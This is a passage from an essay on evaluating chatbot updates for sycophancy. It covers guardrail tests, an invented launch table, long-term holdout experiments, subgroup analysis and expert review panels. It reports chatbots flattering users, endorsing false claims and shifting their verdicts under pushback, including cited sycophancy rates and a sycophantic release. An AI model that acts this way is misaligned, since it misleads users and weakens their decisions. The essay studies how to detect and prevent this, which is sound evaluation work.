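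The guardrail test reverses the usual burden of proof. Ordinarily, a company looks for evidence of harm and releases the update if it finds none, so a harmful update is more likely to pass if the test is small. With a guardrail, the company assumes the measure has worsened by the full margin and has to show that it has worsened by less, if at all. A test too small to show this blocks the release. This matters most for rare harms, because finding no significant increase in them is weak evidence that they haven't increased.

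Guardrails will also block some harmless candidates. If a company has five independent guardrails and a harmless candidate has an 80% chance of passing each, it will pass all five only 33% of the time. Raising that to at least 80% requires a 96% chance of passing each guardrail, and therefore larger tests.

A guardrail against sycophancy could also make the model cold or contrary. Rehani and colleagues found that people who saw a chatbot as more sycophantic also tended to see it as more empathetic, so a judge that penalises sycophancy may also penalise empathy. Complaints about GPT-5's stiffness show that users notice a colder tone. One solution is to leave tone out of the guardrail and test only whether the model's verdict changes, as the opposite-sides test does. That test also catches a contrary model, which has a negative $F$.

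Sinha's *SycoBench-600* tests whether models accept correct suggestions as well as whether they resist incorrect ones. Suppose one model accepts 90% of users' correct suggestions and 20% of their incorrect ones, while another accepts 30% and 2%. The first is much better at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones, but a company that counted only accepted incorrect suggestions would rate the second higher.

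### An invented launch decision

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a company is deciding whether to replace its current model with candidate B. It has A/B tested both models, given each 1,000 prompts containing a false claim, and surveyed 4,000 people from each group two weeks later. It could combine the results into one weighted score or apply guardrails.

| Measure | Current model | Candidate B | Change | Weight | Points | Guardrail |
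|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users who return on a given day | 50% | 50.5% | +1% lift | 5 | +5 | none |
| Answers with a thumbs-up | 2% | 2.06% | +3% lift | 1 | +3 | none |
| False claims endorsed | 12% | 18% | +6 points | −0.5 | −3 | rise of less than 2 points |
| Users who say the advice worked | 70% | 67% | −3 points | 1 | −3 | fall of less than 2 points |

The company releases B under the weighted score, which is +2, but rejects it under the guardrail rule. The 95% confidence interval for the rise in endorsed false claims runs from about 2.9 to 9.1 points, entirely outside the limit. For the survey, the interval runs from a fall of 5 points to a fall of 1 point, so the company can't rule out a larger decline than it allows. B would fail this guardrail even if the measured fall were only 1 point, because the interval would still extend to a fall of 3.

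The weighted score assumes that a gain in one measure can offset a loss in another. With these weights, a 1% lift in daily returns offsets endorsing ten more false claims in every hundred. The company would reject B if it raised the weight on false claims from 0.5 to above 0.83. Managers who want to release B therefore have a reason to choose a low weight on false claims once they have seen the results. Schultzberg and colleagues add that designing a good combined score usually takes long research and wide agreement within the company.

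Under the guardrail rule, no increase in returns can justify breaking a limit. The rule also doesn't distinguish between candidates within the limit, even if one endorses far fewer false claims than another. A company could avoid part of this problem by first removing the candidates that break a guardrail and then ranking the rest by a weighted score.

Five updates in a row could each raise the share of false claims the chatbot endorses by 1 percentage point and still pass this guardrail, given large enough tests, so the company also has to keep an older version for comparison.

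### Keeping some users on the old version

Facebook keeps a holdout group, a set of users who don't get the changes it tests on everyone else. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis explains that such groups let platforms measure the combined effect of many experiments over a long time. He used Facebook's group for a nine-year study of advertising. A chatbot company could keep a small random group on one model for a year and compare its members with everyone else.

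*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes Google experiments that tested whether seeing bad search advertisements teaches people to ignore advertisements in general. One group of users got a changed system, usually for about three months, while another kept the old one. Then both groups got the same system, so any remaining difference in how often they clicked had to come from what they had learned during those months.

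The researchers also wanted results before the three months were over, so they gave the changed system to a second group, whose members they picked anew each day from people who normally had the old one. On any given day, both groups saw the same advertisements, but only the first had weeks of experience with them.

People's willingness to click changed gradually and then levelled off, roughly along an exponential curve. If half of such a change happens in the first six weeks (an invented figure), a two-week test will measure only about 21% of the eventual effect, while a three-month test will measure 78%.

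Hohnhold and colleagues think it is misguided in the long run to add advertisements because a short test might suggest that they bring in more money. They report that both users and the business benefited when Google cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. For websites in general, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, more cautiously expect fewer advertisements to have a neutral or even positive effect on business. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) describes LinkedIn's long experiments on how members' behaviour changes over time with different advertisements.

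A company could use Google's method to study flattery. One group would use a flattering chatbot for three months while another used a different one, and then both would get the same honest chatbot. If the people who had used the flattering chatbot gave more thumbs-down to corrections, they had probably come to prefer flattery. If they came back less often, they may have learned not to trust chatbots. The version with daily changes would work less well, because users would notice the chatbot's personality changing overnight, and its memory would carry over from one model to the other.

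Long tests are expensive, and each one gave Google's researchers only a single data point, so they had to base their predictions on what they call "extremely small data". A chatbot company would have to keep an old model running and safe, and the users kept on it would miss improvements. For example, a group kept on GPT-4o after August 2025 would have had the more sycophantic model. A holdout also can't stop the first bad release, because its results arrive too late. It is most useful for catching a gradual decline and for learning which quick measurements predict lasting benefit.

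### Heavy and vulnerable users

Separate results for each group of users can expose a model that harms a small group while pleasing everyone else, as the chatbot therapist trained by Williams and colleagues did. But if the company defines heavy users by how much they used the chatbot during the test, the candidate model will influence who counts as one, a weakness shared by Meta's measure of depth. Defining heavy users by their use in the month before the test avoids this problem.

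The company also has to choose only a few groups. If it examines 20 independent groups and the candidate has no effect on any of them, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant difference. Announcing the important groups in advance and repeating the test when one of them shows harm would prevent most false alarms.

Identifying vulnerable people is harder, since a company would have to infer loneliness or illness from private conversations. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* warns against treating automated labels as diagnoses. Grouping conversations by subject is less intrusive and still informative. Anthropic found sycophancy in 25% of conversations seeking guidance on relationships and 38% of those on spirituality. Across all guidance conversations, the rate was 18% when people pushed back against Claude, twice the rate when they did not.

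Relationships make up 12% of Anthropic's guidance conversations, so a rise in sycophancy there from 25% to 35% would increase the overall rate by only 1.2 percentage points. Live tests will usually include too few people in a crisis to detect a rise in sycophancy, even when their results are analyzed separately, so offline tests written with clinicians are a better choice for this group.

### Reviewers with a veto

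Expert reviewers can catch faults that nobody thought to measure, as some of OpenAI's testers did with HH. Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake in the launch was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over those testers.

A single reviewer is unreliable, though. Ye and colleagues asked 106 experts to rate how sycophantic 24 kinds of behaviour were. The reliability of one expert's ratings was only 0.18, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, but the average of all 106 reached 0.96. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average of $k$ experts:

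$$\frac{k r}{1 + (k-1) r},$$

where $r$ is the reliability of one. With $r = 0.184$, five reviewers would reach 0.53, ten 0.69 and twenty 0.82. Reviewers who work from the same written rules might agree more than these experts, who rated short descriptions and used their own definitions.

The experts mostly recognised open flattery as sycophantic, but gave nearly neutral ratings to subtler behaviour such as a deferential tone. So a panel may be weakest when a model feels only slightly off. Reviewers would do better if they compared unlabelled answers from both models to the same prompts and had to write down what was wrong. Colleagues can check a specific claim, such as "It agreed with both people in the quarrel", in an hour.

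Managers may also pressure reviewers to approve a model before a deadline, especially if a veto would cost the company money. The company could let the panel delay a launch until somebody has tested its objection, and require managers to give written reasons for overruling it. The test would take a few days, and the written reasons would leave a record of what the managers knew.

### Whose idea of usefulness?

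All these designs let a company reject a model its users like, which can look like paternalism. An adult may want encouragement more than a profit forecast, and the company has no special knowledge of what makes a life go well. As OpenAI argued after the April rollback, one default can't suit everyone.

But a company that relies on clicks is also choosing which of its users' wishes count. A user may enjoy the praise at first but, on reflection, want to know about the $2 margin. Kleinberg and colleagues describe this conflict between a person's impulsive and reflective selves. The company can ask people in advance which kind of answer they want, then test whether the model gives it.

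Social media research suggests that what users say they want would differ from what they click on. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged news feeds according to what they said they wanted. Their feeds were less similar to the feed designed for maximum engagement than randomly ordered feeds were. Participants also said they wanted to see politically diverse views.

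People's stated wishes could still favour agreement. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared ranking by engagement with ranking by stated preferences on Twitter, and warns that using stated preferences might show people more of what they already believe. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to rank, so they couldn't tell what would happen on a whole platform. A chatbot user may likewise ask for honesty in general but dislike it about her own plan.

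The objection is strongest when a company judges contested values, such as whether someone should leave a marriage. It is much weaker against a rule that the model mustn't endorse false claims or change its verdict to suit whoever is asking. Users can still choose a gentle tone or ask outright for the case in favour of their plan. The candle seller is still free to resign and start her business, and she can make a better decision if the chatbot has told her about the $2.
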